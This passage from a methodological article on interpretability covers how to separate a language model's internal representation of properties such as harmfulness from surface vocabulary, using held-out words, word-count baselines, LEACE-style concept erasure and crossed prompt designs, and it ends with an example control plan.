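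The format changed too, from a numbered list to continuous prose. In another part of the study, Dadfar asked for numbered observations of a forest at dawn. Numbered observations of roller coasters would have been a closer match.

### Tests on unseen vocabulary

A probe that has memorised particular words should fail on prompts without them. Splitting the prompts at random into training and test sets doesn't test this, because the same words occur in both sets. Even a split by word can leak, since *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens and can end up in different sets. The paper therefore repeats its analysis with all forms of a word in the same set.

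Researchers can also train a probe on all but one collection of texts and test it on the collection they held out. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines probes that estimate how well learners write a foreign language. Exam topics vary with the learner's level, so a probe could use the topic as a shortcut. A probe can still learn this shortcut when a collection is held out, but relying on it lowers the probe's test score.

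*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. In half of the training data, each scenario included one request for each of the eight combinations of these properties, so the scenario alone did not predict the labels. A typical misleading request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the request needs live data, but the request already contains the answer.

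The table shows how often each method got all three labels right, using Llama 3.1 8B for the probe. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Separate sentence-embedding model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe kept a lead of about 22 points on the misleading requests, so it has access to more than the words. But its own accuracy fell by 34 points, probably because it relies on wording to some extent, though the misleading requests may also be harder in other ways.

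### Word counts as a baseline

A word-count baseline is a classifier that receives only the counts of words and short phrases in a text. If it does nearly as well as a probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. In an extreme case, word counts separated test prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly.

How well word counts predict a property depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For sentiment, which depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad", they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations. For sycophantic answers, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word counts came within 0.03 of the probe in Gemma-3-12B and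 within 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) cites averages of 0.931 for word counts and 0.946 for a probe on Gemma-2-2B across 500 concepts in the AxBench benchmark.

Two classifiers can reach the same accuracy from different evidence, so a probe that scores the same as a word-count baseline does not necessarily rely on vocabulary. A probe that scores higher may still rely on it. Similar words have similar activations, so a probe trained on "bomb" may recognise "grenade", which a word count treats as unrelated. The sentence-embedding baseline that Choo and colleagues used is a fairer comparison in this respect. A baseline can also look weak because it was trained on too little data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports a toxicity score of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500.

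### Removing a lexical direction

If the prompts already exist, a researcher can try to remove the wording from the activations. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, removes a probe's direction and checks whether the model's output changes. For a direction w of length 1:

new activation = activation − (projection onto w) × w

To control for vocabulary, the researcher fits w to a wording-only contrast, removes it, and checks whether the effect attributed to the property survives.

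After one direction is removed, another probe may still detect the wording along a different one. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it uses, until new probes fail. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) warns that linear removal methods also remove information the task needs.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs a single step. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that varies with the label, and reverses the scaling. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the label from the activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a non-linear classifier may still recover the label. A language model's later layers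 might recover it too, because they are non-linear.

LEACE did better than the iterative method in later tests. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both with mean projection, which removes the difference-in-means direction. In two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the model more than the iterative method did, so the harm from the iterative method could not count as evidence about the property. This never happened with LEACE or mean projection.

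*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to remove concepts from each of BERT's 12 layers. Removing negation brought minimal pairs 3.2% closer together at layer 3 and 9.9% closer at layer 11, while random removals of equal strength changed the distance by at most 0.3%. Eight of 11 checks confirmed that the removal was specific to its concept. One of the three failed checks used a task that BERT got right 96.3% of the time, which left little room for a drop.

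LEACE also assumes that the concept can be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026) therefore applies it to medical symptoms but not to gender or occupation. By the same reasoning, LEACE suits alarming words, which a prompt can lack, better than style, which every prompt has. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove source or language information from document representations and found that it helped most when the unwanted feature was prominent.

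### Overlapping directions

If the directions for vocabulary and harm overlap, removing one shortens the other. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that when two directions have cosine similarity ρ, removing one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, which is 91% for ρ = 0.3, 64% for ρ = 0.6 and 19% for ρ = 0.9. A different linear map can remove the vocabulary direction and preserve the harm direction completely, but it must stretch some other differences by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 when ρ = 0.9.

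*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure whether a method has isolated one attribute from others. Suppose a researcher has found directions in Llama2-7B that seem to encode a city's continent. Patching them from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia". Patching them into "People in Paris speak" should not change the answer "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes, the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is their average.

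Patching the whole activation scored about 40%, since it tends to change every attribute at once. The best method optimised its directions for both goals. It scored 60% on new cities, people and other items, and 66% on new prompt templates. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable.

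Separation also improved with depth, with the Iso score for the country directions rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Harm might likewise be inseparable from alarming vocabulary at layer 8 but separable at layer 16. If so, removing the vocabulary at every layer would make harm seem to emerge later than it does.

### When matching removes the property

The main objection to these controls is that making the wording of prompts identical may also remove the property under study, because some properties consist partly of words. This over-matching can make a layer look unresponsive to a property that the prompts no longer contain.

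Choo and colleagues define their label for requests that would change something by the literal verb. "Book a hotel" counts, but "find a hotel" does not, even if the user intends to book a room later. Two requests with the same verbs would usually have the same label, so a probe that responds to those verbs is detecting the property it is meant to detect.

A crossed design exposes over-matching because the researcher has to write prompts for every combination of vocabulary and property. If nobody can write a convincing toxic message without toxic words, the experiment cannot separate toxicity from vocabulary, and the researcher learns this before running the model.

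An unusual interaction is another warning sign. Suppose the harmful requests without alarming words had scored 1 instead of 7. Harm would then add 5 to the score when the words are alarming and 0 when they are not, an interaction of 5. A study that used only requests without alarming words would have led to the conclusion that the layer does not respond to harm.

Either the model recognises harm only through alarming words, or the rewritten requests are no longer harmful. A positive control can distinguish these. The researcher asks people to rate the requests without telling them which set each belongs to, and also checks whether the model's answers differ:

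- If people no longer rate the rewritten requests as harmful, matching has removed the property.
- If people rate them as harmful but the model treats them like harmless ones, the model depends on the alarming words.
- If both people and the model still distinguish them, the information must be somewhere in the model, and the researcher has looked at the wrong layer, token or direction.

Removing a vocabulary direction needs a similar check. After removing it, the researcher can test whether a probe still separates a request about feeding rat poison to a dog from one about keeping rat poison away from a dog. Both requests contain the same alarming words, so a failure suggests that the erasure also removed information about harm.

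### A control plan for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that layer 14 of a 32-layer chat model carries the harmfulness of a request. The output is the logit difference between "yes" and "no" after the question "Is this request harmful?" A reasonable plan would be:

1. Write four requests on each of 60 subjects, crossing harm with alarming words. Match their length in tokens, and balance details such as neighbours and verbs. Set aside 30 subjects whose alarming words do not occur in the rest.
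2. Have people rate the requests, and check that the model's own answers distinguish harmful from harmless ones with both kinds of wording. Rewrite any that fail before looking at activations.
3. Train a word-count classifier for harm on 30 subjects and test it on the other 30. Accuracy well above 50% means that some wording still gives the answer away.
4. On the first 30 subjects, patch the last token at every layer, in both directions. One set of patches changes harm and keeps the vocabulary type, and another changes the vocabulary type and keeps harm.
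5. In half of the donor prompts, ask "Is this request harmless?" instead. A patch that merely copies a finished "yes" or "no" will then give the wrong answer.
6. Choose the layer from these results, and test it once on the 30 new subjects, with one average per subject. Include control patches from harmful requests about other subjects, which should still work if the layer carries harm in general, and from random vectors, which should not.
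7. Remove a vocabulary direction fitted to the harmless requests, and repeat the harm patch. Remove random directions for comparison.

The plan should also state in advance what each outcome would mean. These are invented normalised effects at layer 14 on the new subjects:

| Harm patch, alarming words | Harm patch, plain words | Wording patch | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | The layer carries harm largely independently of these words |
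| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The layer carries both harm and vocabulary |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | The effect of harm depends on alarming words |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | The layer mainly carries vocabulary |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither has much effect at this layer and token |

Even the result in the top row doesn't support the claim about layer 14 in particular unless neighbouring layers have clearly smaller effects. If layers 10 to 18 all score about 0.6, the researcher should report that range of layers.
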